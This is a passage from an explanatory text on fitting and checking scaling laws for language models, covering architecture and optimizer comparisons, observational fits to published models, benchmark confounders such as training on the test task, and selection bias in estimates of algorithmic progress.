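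They started with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced its modern components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3. A newer way of encoding each token's position reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function reduced it by a factor of 1.17. Moving the normalization step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, reduced it by a factor of 1.87. Changes to the learning-rate schedule reduced it by a factor of less than 1.05. These effects overlapped, so a transformer with four of the changes reversed needed only 1.33 times the compute, rather than the roughly 3.5 times obtained by multiplying their separate factors.

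They then added the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a fixed-size memory forward. They also added rough figures from other studies for better datasets, better tokenizers, and mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks. The total at this small scale was about 76.

To see whether any of the savings grow with scale, they trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters, on the same web text. They tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture and set the loss floor to 1.9 for all of them.

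| Architecture | Compute exponent | R² |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 0.980 |
| Transformer with older components | 0.089 | 0.998 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 0.999 |

With these exponents, the modern transformer's saving over the LSTM grows by a factor of about 2.4 for every tenfold increase in compute. The saving was a factor of about 8 at the scale of the first experiments. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a large training run in 2023.

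| Change | Saving at 1.3 × 10^22 operations | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer scaled by Kaplan and colleagues' rule | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data to Chinchilla's rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes that they treat as scale-invariant | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The first two changes are scale-dependent and together account for 88% of the progress. The figure for rebalancing comes from a calculation with Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, not from new training runs.

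The total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the rest could come from data selection, tokenizers, errors in the exponents or many small innovations that they didn't test. Their rough figures of 3 for datasets and 1.6 for tokenizers would together account for a factor of 4.8.

The total is also very sensitive to the exponents. If the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the loss at 10^16 operations unchanged, the total would be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The paper's abstract gives another figure, 6,930. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the progress in all of these cases, so that conclusion is more reliable than the total.

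The largest runs used roughly 10^17 operations, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that better settings might improve the LSTM's slope, since they found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. That is plausible, because they used a single batch size for LSTMs of every size, the kind of fixed choice that distorted Kaplan and colleagues' ladder. The LSTMs also learned from gradients that reached back only 32 tokens, while the transformers could use 128. If larger LSTMs would have benefited more from a longer reach, the true gap between the exponents is smaller than the measured one.

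Other evidence is mixed. The modern transformer's exponent is close to the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that Porian and colleagues found, and a 2021 study of speech models also found a steeper slope for transformers than for LSTMs. But a 2022 study of machine translation found little difference in data exponents between transformers and a transformer-LSTM hybrid.

Even the changes in the third row may not be exactly scale-invariant. The exponents of the older and modern transformers differ by only 0.004, but over seven orders of magnitude that difference would double the saving.

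Scale-dependent improvements also make the measured pace of progress depend on the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers seems to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but shows no progress after the first model when compared with ordinary transformers. This is because Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture-of-experts models are twice as efficient as ordinary transformers at every scale.

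### Olmo Hybrid and the common exponent

The gap between LSTMs and transformers is unusually large. When two architectures scale more similarly, even a carefully controlled ladder may not show whether they differ in the exponent or only in the coefficient.

In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) compared three architectures. One was an ordinary transformer, which uses attention in every layer. Another used only Gated DeltaNet layers, which carry a fixed-size memory forward as an LSTM does but are faster to train. The third was a hybrid with one attention layer for every three Gated DeltaNet layers. They trained each architecture at seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, and measured the loss at five ratios from 10 to 160 tokens per parameter. All the models used the same data and optimizer settings.

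They first fitted the Chinchilla formula to each architecture with all five constants free. The table gives three of the constants, with 95% intervals.

| | Transformer | Hybrid | Gated DeltaNet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size exponent α | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.34) | 0.23 (0.15 to 0.27) | 0.18 (0.14 to 0.26) |
| Data exponent β | 0.21 (0.15 to 0.30) | 0.22 (0.18 to 0.27) | 0.23 (0.19 to 0.26) |
| Data coefficient B | 83 (30 to 495) | 82 (37 to 220) | 103 (52 to 215) |
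| R² | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

All three curves fit very closely, but the intervals overlap so much that the constants can't be compared. As in Qin and colleagues' fit, a tiny change in an exponent can offset a large change in its coefficient. At 10 billion tokens, for example, raising β by 0.01 and B by 26% leaves the penalty the same.

Merrill and colleagues therefore set both exponents to 0.22, roughly the average of the free estimates, for all three architectures and refitted only the coefficients and the floor. The hybrid's data coefficient B was then 83.7 (80.2 to 87.1), clearly below the transformer's 94.9 (88.7 to 102.0). If the exponents are equal across architectures, the transformer needs about 1.8 times as many tokens to match the hybrid's data penalty at any scale. R² barely changed, so the runs give no reason to reject a common exponent.

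The free fits don't justify assuming a shared exponent either. Fixing the exponents assumes that the slopes are the same, and the result for B depends on that assumption. At 10 billion tokens, a difference of about 0.005 between the two values of β would have the same effect as the whole gap in B, and the free fits can't exclude differences ten times as large. The narrow intervals for B apply only if the exponents are exactly 0.22. They also depend on treating the 35 measurements for each architecture as independent, although these came from only seven training runs.

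The projection that the hybrid's advantage grows with scale comes from the free fit, in which its token saving rises from a factor of 1.3 at 1 billion parameters to 1.9 at 70 billion. A factor of 1 would mean no saving. The interval at 70 billion runs from 0.7 to 5.8, and only one of the six projected model sizes, 3 billion, has an interval that excludes 1.

The best evidence for the hybrid comes from comparing it with a transformer at 7 billion parameters, with each model trained on more than 5 trillion tokens. The hybrid matched the transformer's final loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens. Across the full set of test texts, its loss was 2.14, compared with 2.17 for the transformer. The free fits predicted both losses to within 0.3%. For a transformer with 32 billion parameters, their error was 1.7%, which is larger than the gap between the two architectures at 7 billion. There was no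 hybrid of that size.

The fit with a common exponent predicts the gap at 7 billion parameters less accurately. It gives the transformer a slightly lower floor than the hybrid, 1.55 against 1.58, which cancels the hybrid's advantage in data, so the formulas predict almost the same loss for both models. This prediction is uncertain because the intervals for the floors overlap, and using a common exponent makes the comparison depend on these poorly determined floors.

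Merrill and colleagues also support the shared exponent with a theory in which language consists of many separate tasks, and how often those tasks occur in the data determines the exponent. Under this theory, an architecture that can represent more of the tasks has a lower curve with the same exponent. One of their experiments fits the theory poorly, because a version of Gated DeltaNet that is probably less expressive scaled about as well as the full version.

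### The case for universal exponents

*Neural Scaling Universality*, by Yizhou Liu and Jeff Gore, extends the claim to all current language models and derives specific exponents. In their account, loss falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time because of softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. Loss also falls in inverse proportion to width, because the model stores more features than it has dimensions and the features interfere, and to depth, because the layers average out one another's errors.

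The number of parameters grows as width squared times depth. If a model keeps its proportions as it grows, width and depth both grow as N^(1/3), and so, if training time is proportional to the amount of data,

L = floor + c_N/N^(1/3) + c_D/D^(1/3)

When Liu and Gore let the exponents vary, they got a data exponent of 0.34 for the Chinchilla runs and 0.35 for Farseer. The size exponent for Farseer was 0.30. The two families' closeness to one-third is impressive because they were trained independently.

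However, they left out 10 of the 245 Chinchilla runs and 80 of the 404 Farseer runs as undertrained, and chose the cutoffs that gave the smallest standard errors. The size exponent also depends on the assumption that the two penalties add up. With the formula in *Skaling*, which lets them interact, the parameter penalty on the Farseer data shrinks with an exponent of only about 0.13 when data is plentiful.

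Their evidence comes only from ordinary transformers, so it does not cover the LSTM comparison. They predict that mixture-of-experts models will have the same exponents but did not test this.

Liu and Gore also suggest that exponents depend on the data early in training and only later settle near one-third. This could explain why the exponents in the LSTM comparison are well below the one-sixth that Liu and Gore predict for compute. If so, exponents from models with fewer than 30 million parameters may not hold at 10^22 operations, and the extrapolated saving of 352 would be in doubt.

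### Architectures and optimizers that change rank

An older study, *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022), found large differences between architectures. It trained more than 100 models of ten architectures and fitted a line to each architecture's performance against the logarithm of compute. The slope was 0.54 for the ordinary transformer, 0.25 for Performer, which uses a cheaper approximation of attention, and 0.23 for Switch, an early mixture-of-experts model. The best architecture also changed with scale. Switch had a lower loss than the ordinary transformer at the four smaller sizes but a higher one at the largest, 1.62 against 1.49.

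Tay and colleagues warn that they scaled the largest Switch model poorly. A line fitted to all five Switch models in their main results has a slope of 0.36, but leaving out the largest raises the slope to 0.50, close to the transformer's.

Every model in the study was also trained for the same number of steps, using settings close to those of T5, a standard transformer. Fixing the amount of training adds a second limit on how low each curve can fall, and the settings may have suited the ordinary transformer best. The study is good evidence that the architectures' rankings can change under a shared training setup, but it can't show how each architecture would scale with a setup of its own.

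Recent comparisons of optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into parameter updates, disagree in a similar way. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) fitted power laws to AdamW, the standard choice, to the newer Muon, and to a modified version of Muon. All three exponents were about 0.05. To reach a loss of 2.635, AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon and 2.01 times as much as the modified Muon, so the improvement was almost entirely in the coefficient.

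*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) fitted the Chinchilla formula separately to AdamW and Muon and got quite different exponents: 0.156 and 0.186 for model size, and 0.280 and 0.207 for data. The fitted curves predict that Muon falls behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters. But with the published constants, the predicted gap in loss at that size is only about 0.002, which is too small to count as evidence of a reversal because the typical error of either fit is larger (0.003 and 0.005).

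*On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that optimizers like Muon can change the exponent, by an amount that depends on the data. These optimizers make a model learn strong and weak patterns at more similar speeds, so they should help most when the patterns differ greatly in strength. The paper tested this in simplified settings with controlled data. It also cites a 2025 report that the speedup from Muon and a similar optimizer shrank to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, which is hard to reconcile with a steeper slope.

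*Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) fits the exponents on one reference optimizer, reuses them for the others, and fits only the scaling factors separately for each. This made the fits tighter and more stable for five optimizers. Fitting fewer constants tends to make a fit more stable even if the true exponents differ, so the greater stability is weak evidence that the exponents are equal.

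For mixture-of-experts models, *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) found that the saving over ordinary transformers grows with compute. Its formula predicts a saving of more than a factor of 7 at 10^22 operations for a design with 3.1% of its experts active. The formula was fitted only to designs that saved less than a factor of 6, and it accurately predicted the savings of designs that saved more. In the theory of *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), by contrast, the exponents match those of ordinary transformers if N counts only the parameters active for each token, and adding experts mainly changes the constants. If the saving grows with compute, the constant factor of 2 in the LSTM analysis is too low for large models.

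### A procedure for comparing two methods

Before comparing methods, researchers need to tune each one with an equal search over the same settings at several model sizes. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026), for example, found that most of the apparent gain from a change to Muon's weight decay came from a poorly tuned baseline, although a small real advantage remained and grew with model size.

The two ladders also need the same training text, the same test text and the same way of counting compute. The 6ND rule's error depends on the architecture, which is another reason to count operations directly. The rule greatly overstates the compute of a mixture-of-experts model if N includes inactive experts, and the attention compute it leaves out is smaller for a hybrid.

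The analyst can then fit the runs twice, once with shared exponents and once with separate ones. If the separate fit is clearly better, the exponents probably differ. If the two fits are about equally good, as with Olmo Hybrid, the runs can't show whether the exponents differ, and the analyst should report both forecasts. The analyst also has to decide whether to assume that the methods share a floor. That is reasonable if the floor is simply the unpredictability of the test text, but it may not be possible to test this assumption with the available runs.

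The last step is to train both methods at a larger size where the two fits disagree. In the comparison of AdamW and Muon, the fitted formulas give Muon a loss 0.016 lower than AdamW's at 1.2 billion parameters. If the exponents were equal and the gap shrank in proportion to the reducible loss, Muon's loss would still be about 0.011 lower at 7 billion. The separate fits predict that it would be 0.002 higher. These forecasts differ by 0.013, so a pair of 7-billion-parameter runs could distinguish them only if random variation between runs were well below that. The test has to compare the measured gap between the methods with the gap each fit predicted, because an error of just 1% in either model's predicted loss would be 0.026, twice the difference between the forecasts.

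## Correcting fits built from published models

The largest training runs cost too much to repeat with one choice changed, and the companies that pay for them rarely publish the smaller runs that came before. To estimate how performance grows at that scale, forecasters therefore collect published models, estimate each one's training compute, and fit a curve to their benchmark scores. An observational fit like this requires no new training runs and covers a wider range of compute than any single ladder of training runs.

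Analysts who use published models can't control how those models differ. Release date, data, architecture, training method and developer all change along with compute, so the omitted-variable formula applies with several confounders at once. Analysts often can't add these factors to the regression because they don't know them. As König and colleagues point out, companies routinely keep even the parameter counts of proprietary models secret, and developers who release their models' weights often don't disclose the data mix.

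### Comparing models within a family

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, proposed a way to fit scaling laws to about 100 public models without assuming that they share a training recipe. Their main analysis covers 77 base models, which are pretrained but not instruction-tuned, from 21 families. A family is a set of models of different sizes from one developer, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

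Ruan and colleagues began with the models' scores on eight benchmarks and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sums of scores that capture most of the differences between models. One weighted average of all eight benchmarks accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three sums together accounted for about 97%. They treat the three sums as measures of general, reasoning and programming capability.

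They then fitted a separate line for each family:

capability = θ × log C + ν

The slope θ measures how efficiently the family turns extra compute into capability, and ν is its starting level. The table gives the slopes for general capability in six of the families.

| Family | Gain in general capability from ten times the compute | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.43 | 0.97 |
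| Llama | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| Falcon | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| Pythia | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| OPT | 0.13 | 0.98 |

(The R² values are less impressive than they look, since a family typically has only three to five models at different scales.)

In the last step, they pooled all the families and fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts the score on a harder task from the three capability measures. To test it, they fitted the curve to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. For two arithmetic tasks, they cut the compute limit to a quarter of that because too many of the weaker models had near-perfect scores. The table compares this curve's typical errors with those of a curve that uses compute alone.

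| Task | Error when predicting from compute | Error when predicting from capability |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 points | 6 points |
| Answering questions in Persian | 14 points | 6 points |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 points | 11 points |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 points | 10 points |

Ruan and colleagues also published their formulas in May 2024 and report that the predictions held up when they checked them four months later against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. They separately fitted a curve to weaker models' scores on AgentBench, which measures how well models act over many rounds, and it predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 to within about 1.5 points.

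Only the family lines are protected from differences between developers. Comparing the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models holds the developer, data and method nearly constant, so a better recipe at another company can't change the line's slope. The S-shaped curve pools every family and doesn't include compute as a variable. The successful tests were of that curve, with the stronger models' actual benchmark scores as inputs. To forecast a model that doesn't exist yet, an analyst would first have to estimate those scores by extending a family line, and much less evidence supports that step.

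The slopes of the family lines also measure different things. Every Llama 2 model was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so that family's slope measures the effect of model size with the amount of data fixed. In a family whose larger models also train on more data, the slope combines both effects. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that efficiency may vary even within a family, and that they did not account for benchmark questions leaking into the training data. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025), which proposes a rival method, objects that fitting a separate coefficient for every family and benchmark requires estimating too many constants and predicts poorly.

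### Newer models have practised for the test

Some apparent gains in compute efficiency may come from better preparation for the benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call such preparation "training on the test task". Developers can do this without cheating. Some add instructions and worked answers to their pretraining data, and others choose the data mix that raises benchmark scores. Technical reports for new models began to mention these practices in late 2023.

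Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues evaluated 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and split them at November 2023. They used MMLU, whose questions are multiple-choice, and GSM8K, which consists of grade-school math problems. Then they fitted this equation:

accuracy = chance + α × (log compute above a threshold) + θ × N

N is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. That advantage was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

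They then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice material, which was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. The advantage fell to half a point on each benchmark, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The practice helped older models a great deal and newer models only a little.

As a check, the researchers produced the advantage artificially. Using only older models, they fine-tuned copies for the benchmark tasks and compared them with unmodified copies. The fine-tuned copies scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K, and the gap disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned both groups further.

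Changing the question format produced the same pattern without any fine-tuning. ARC Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (everyday situations to complete) normally use a "cloze" format, in which evaluators check which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote both as multiple-choice questions that list the options, as MMLU does, and converted MMLU to the cloze format.

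| Benchmark | Gap between newer and older models, cloze | Gap, multiple choice | Gap, multiple choice after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |
| MMLU | 0.8 points | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |

Skill at multiple-choice questions explains all three rows, whereas memorizing leaked MMLU questions would not explain why newer models pulled ahead on ARC and HellaSwag as soon as the format changed.

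König and colleagues call the fine-tuning approach powerful but object that it measures how adaptable each model is to the test task rather than how pretraining affects capability. A model that could already do mathematics and one that learned it from 600,000 practice problems could end with the same score.

The objection is weaker for MMLU than for GSM8K. On MMLU, the newer models' advantage almost disappears in the cloze format without any fine-tuning, which independently supports the fine-tuning result. The researchers ran no comparable test for GSM8K. Part of the 19-point gap there may be a real improvement in mathematics that the older models then also gained from the practice material.

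The more closely date and compute moved together, the more this distorts a compute slope. Suppose that the share of newer models in a sample rises by 30 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute (an invented figure). A regression without a date term would then overstate the MMLU gain from ten times the compute by 0.3 × 7.3, or about 2 points.

Fitting each model family separately doesn't completely remove this problem. Before fine-tuning, every Pythia model scored no better than chance on MMLU and GSM8K, the two benchmarks with the largest weights in Ruan and colleagues' measure of general capability. After fine-tuning, Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 followed very similar trends. Pythia's shallow slope in the table of families may therefore reflect a lack of training for these tests more than poor use of compute.

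### When developers choose compute to suit their methods

A date term can account for improvements that the whole field shares, but not for differences between laboratories in the same year. The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress, the factor of 22,000, comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. The study fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula to published models and let the effective amounts of parameters and data grow at a constant rate each year. Parker Whitfill pointed out that this treats every laboratory in a given year as equally good.

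In reality some laboratories have better methods than others, and they see the results of small experiments before they decide how large a model to train. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, works out what happens if that decision depends on the quality of their methods. To keep the algebra short, he ignores the loss floor and the limit from model size:

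ln(loss) = constant - β × ln D - β_year × year - β × ε

Here ε is the part of a laboratory's algorithmic quality that no dataset records. The rate of progress, r = β_year / β, is the yearly growth in data that would lower the loss as much as a year's improvement in methods does.

Suppose that laboratories with better methods also use more data than others in the same year, so that ε rises by c for each unit of ln D once the common time trend is removed. The regression sees only D, so it credits data with both effects:

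fitted β = β × (1 + c)

Datasets also grow over time, by g units of ln D a year. Since the regression has given data too much credit, it has less improvement left to assign to the calendar:

fitted β_year = β_year - β × c × g

Dividing the second line by the first gives

fitted progress = (r - c × g) / (1 + c)

A positive c lowers the numerator and raises the denominator, so the regression understates progress. If c is between -1 and 0, both effects reverse and the regression overstates progress. For example, if the true rate is 0.45 and g = 0.5, the fitted rate is 0.29 when c is 0.2 and 0.69 when c is -0.2.

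Whitfill doesn't claim to know the sign of c. The companies with the most data may also have the best engineers, which would make c positive. But c could also be negative, because a company whose methods are good enough to lead the market with a modest dataset has little reason to pay for a massive one.

Whitfill also ran simulations with the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study. He set the true rate of progress at 45% a year and varied the correlation between hidden quality and data, with 1,000 simulations for each value. The regression estimated 16.5% a year at a correlation of 0.5 and 93% at -0.5. He warns against taking the exact magnitudes too seriously, because they depend on how much hidden quality varies, which he had to assume.

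One sign that the 2024 study overstated progress is that it estimated β at about 0.04, while controlled experiments put it at about 0.37. If selection caused the whole difference, the study would have overstated progress about ninefold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the study attributes its low β to the scale of the models in its dataset.

I doubt that selection explains most of the gap. Cutting the yearly rate to a ninth would reduce the total saving from 22,000-fold to about threefold, which is less than the roughly eightfold saving that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured just from replacing LSTMs with small transformers.

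Whitfill suggests two remedies. Researchers can assign compute or algorithms at random, which in practice means training a ladder of models. Or they can look for an instrument, something that changes how much compute a laboratory uses but is unrelated to the quality of its methods. A late delivery of chips might qualify. The analyst would isolate the drop in compute that the delay caused and measure how much performance fell with it. Even this example is doubtful, because a laboratory that is short of chips may work harder on its algorithms.

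### Estimating the compute effect before the time trend

Another way to reduce the bias is to estimate the effect of compute where the algorithms are fixed, and only then ask how much improvement is left over for each year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with data from the research organization Epoch AI. They first combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability number per model. On this scale, GPT-4 gets 1.60 and GPT-5 gets 2.65. They then wrote

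capability = k × ln(compute) + b

They estimated k separately within three families (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), each with a fixed recipe. They then used k to calculate b, the algorithmic quality, for every model with a compute estimate, and measured how fast b rose among frontier models. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

| Family that supplies k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in compute needed (95% interval) |
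|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold (2 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold (1 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold (7 to 50) |

The central estimate, with k averaged over the families, is about sixfold a year, but the plausible range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. The estimate is so sensitive to k because a lower k both attributes more of the improvement to algorithms and makes each unit of b worth more compute. The researchers could not find out why k is so low for Llama 3.1. They are suspicious of that result but saw no strong reason to exclude it.

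They also estimated k by pooling all the models with compute estimates. This uses far more models, but they warn that it probably overestimates k, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms. Overestimating k makes progress look too slow, so even a precise pooled estimate could be wrong.

This design protects k from Whitfill's problem, since hidden differences between laboratories can't affect a comparison within one family. But the yearly rise in b still includes anything that raised benchmark scores at equal compute. Training on the test task probably accounts for part of the sixfold figure, because the 38 benchmarks include MMLU, GSM8K, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag.

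The calculation also assumes that k never improves, so that better methods save the same share of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues say they didn't have enough data to test this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that the savings for transformers depend on scale, which makes the assumption look doubtful.

### Which scores rise reliably with size

Even a well-corrected slope may depend on which score the analyst plots on the vertical axis. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined this with more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights. The leaderboard uses six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and IFEval (following instructions).

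They used the models' answers to individual questions to split performance into a general factor, which affects all six benchmarks, and a specific factor for each benchmark, which covers what its questions have in common beyond the general factor. They then regressed every factor on the logarithm of model size using a mixed-effects regression, which estimates a shared effect of size while allowing each group of contributors to deviate from it. This matters because many leaderboard entries are modified copies of a few base models, so the 4,000 entries are far from independent.

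To express how stable a slope is, they calculated its reliability:

reliability = slope² / (slope² + variance of the slope)

A reliability of 0.5 means that the slope typically varies by as much as its own average size.

| Factor | Effect of ten times the parameters | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| General | 1.05 | 0.97 |
| Specific to MMLU-Pro | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Specific to MATH Level 5 (competition problems) | 0.13 | 0.18 |
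| Specific to GPQA | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Specific to BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | -0.05 | 0.05 |
| Specific to IFEval | -0.08 | 0.39 |

(For the sixth benchmark, MuSR, the paper's text reports a small negative effect and its table a small positive one, so the sign is unclear.)

Larger models are reliably better in general, but size has a clear additional benefit only for the knowledge that MMLU-Pro tests. The specific factor for following instructions depended mostly on how developers tuned the model after pretraining.

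The reliability of the size slope was only 0.53 for raw benchmark scores. Hardy and colleagues caution that this figure isn't directly interchangeable with those in the table, because it measures variation across different things. Differences between benchmarks caused 30% of the instability, differences between contributors 17%, and differences between architectures 13%. An analyst who fits one line to a mixture of benchmark scores may therefore find an unstable slope even if general capability rises steadily with size.

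The study used parameter counts rather than compute, and its regression has no terms for training tokens or release date. These omissions matter because small models now train on far more data than they used to. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters closely matched Llama 2 with 70 billion, at similar compute. The general factor's slope is good evidence that size matters across this leaderboard, but it can't be used to estimate the effect of extra compute.

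### A procedure for published models

An analyst with a table of published models can start by fitting a separate line to each family that has at least three or four sizes, and noting whether the amount of data grew with model size. If the family slopes agree, a pooled estimate has some justification. If they differ as much as the slopes for Llama 2 and OPT do, an average will describe neither family, and the spread is the more useful result. König and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because pooling makes an estimate more precise but hides differences between recipes.

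The next step is a regression on all the models, with terms for date and developer. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, provide a worked case with 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025:

log-odds of the MMLU-Pro score = constant + effect of log compute + effect of release period + effect of developer + remainder

Ten times the compute raised the log-odds by 0.79, which would take a model's score from 30% to about 49%. Matching a late-2024 score in early 2023 would have required 7.5 times the compute, which implies roughly 3.5-fold progress a year. By the developer terms, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft got 60 times as much.

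Mertens and colleagues divided the two and a half years into three periods, so any improvement that was correlated with compute within a period still counts as an effect of compute, though they report that their results were robust to other specifications. A developer term covers everything that sets a company apart, including better algorithms, training on the test task, and the use of larger models to write training data for small ones. Microsoft's figure could come from any of these. Even after all the corrections, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th. The terms leave 32% to 47% of the variation in performance unexplained, depending on the sample.

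Adding a date term also has drawbacks. If the correlation between date and log compute is 0.9, only 19% of the variance in log compute remains after accounting for date. The standard error of the compute slope more than doubles if the noise stays the same. Hidden quality also biases the slope more, because c in Whitfill's formula is the covariance between quality and data divided by the remaining variance. With 19% of the variance left, the same covariance makes c about five times as large. The pooled slope therefore needs checking against the family slopes, which don't depend on the date term.

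The analyst should then refit the regression, leaving out one family at a time. Leaving out single models is too weak a test, because a model's siblings and modified copies stay in the data and share its peculiarities. The estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* show how much can depend on one family. This table averages the published values of k and Δb for the remaining families.

| Families used | Rough yearly fall in compute needed |
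|---|---|
| All three | 7-fold |
| Without Llama | 8-fold |
| Without Llama 2 | 10-fold |
| Without Llama 3.1 | 4-fold |

(The paper's own central estimate of sixfold comes from a slightly different calculation.)

Last comes a list of the confounders that none of these terms measure.

| Unmeasured factor | Likely effect on the compute slope | What could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the test task | Too steep, if larger models practised more | The same fine-tuning for every model, or another question format |
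| Quality and mix of the training data | Too steep, if data improved as compute grew | The data mix, where developers document it |
| Methods that influenced the choice of compute | Either direction | Random assignment or an instrument |
| Training data written by larger models | Too shallow, if mostly small models benefit | Leaving out such models, where developers disclose them |
| Weak models that developers never released | Either direction | Complete records of training runs |

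*Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) includes the data mix as a variable in a fit to published models whose developers documented their mix. This fit predicts the benchmark scores of held-out models better than the Chinchilla formula does. The paper describes its coefficients as associations, since developers who chose a certain mix may have differed in other ways too. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) proposes comparing models' scores across benchmarks to detect whether scores on one benchmark became inflated after that benchmark was released.

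Where nothing can measure a factor, the analyst can still calculate how much it would matter. Whitfill's formula also works in reverse:

true progress = fitted progress × (1 + c) + c × g

If a regression gives a rate of 0.45 and g is 0.5, the true rate would be 0.26 if c is -0.2 and 0.64 if c is 0.2. A forecaster who can't rule out either value of c should include that whole range in the forecast, along with the regression's standard error.

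## Checking the step from loss to task performance

Analysts who work from published models usually have benchmark scores but no comparable losses. Developers who train their own ladder of models have both, and their scaling laws are most reliable for loss. But most people care less about loss than about whether a model will solve math problems or write working code, so forecasters have to use loss to predict task scores, also known as downstream performance.

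Developers usually forecast a large model's task performance in two steps, which *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes as the traditional approach. They first fit a curve of loss against compute for small models and use it to predict the large model's loss. Then they fit a curve of task score against loss for the same small models and use it to convert the predicted loss into a predicted score. Meta did this for Llama 3, according to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025). Meta used compute to predict the loss on the correct answers to multiple-choice questions, then converted that loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve.

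### How a small error in loss grows

An S-shaped curve is nearly flat where models are guessing, steep in the middle, and flat again near a perfect score. Here is an invented one for questions with four options, where guessing scores 25%:

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(20 × (L - 2.2)))

The table shows what happens if the first step predicts a loss that is 1% too high.

| True loss | True accuracy | Predicted accuracy | Error |
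|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 0.5 points |
| 2.3 | 33.9% | 30.9% | 3.0 points |
| 2.2 | 62.5% | 54.4% | 8.1 points |
| 2.1 | 91.1% | 87.2% | 3.9 points |
| 2.0 | 98.7% | 98.0% | 0.6 points |

A 1% error in predicted loss would count as a success in most tests, but in the middle of this curve it throws off the predicted accuracy by 8 points.

The second curve, from loss to task score, also has to be right. If every model in the ladder has a loss above 2.4, all their scores are within 1.4 points of guessing. On a test with 1,000 questions, chance alone moves a score by about that much, so these models reveal little about where scores will start to rise or how steeply. Scores rise as loss falls from 2.4 to 2.0. With a loss floor of 1.7 and a compute exponent of 0.15, that drop takes about 280 times as much compute, so a ladder can easily fail to cover it.

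### Averages over tasks and single tasks

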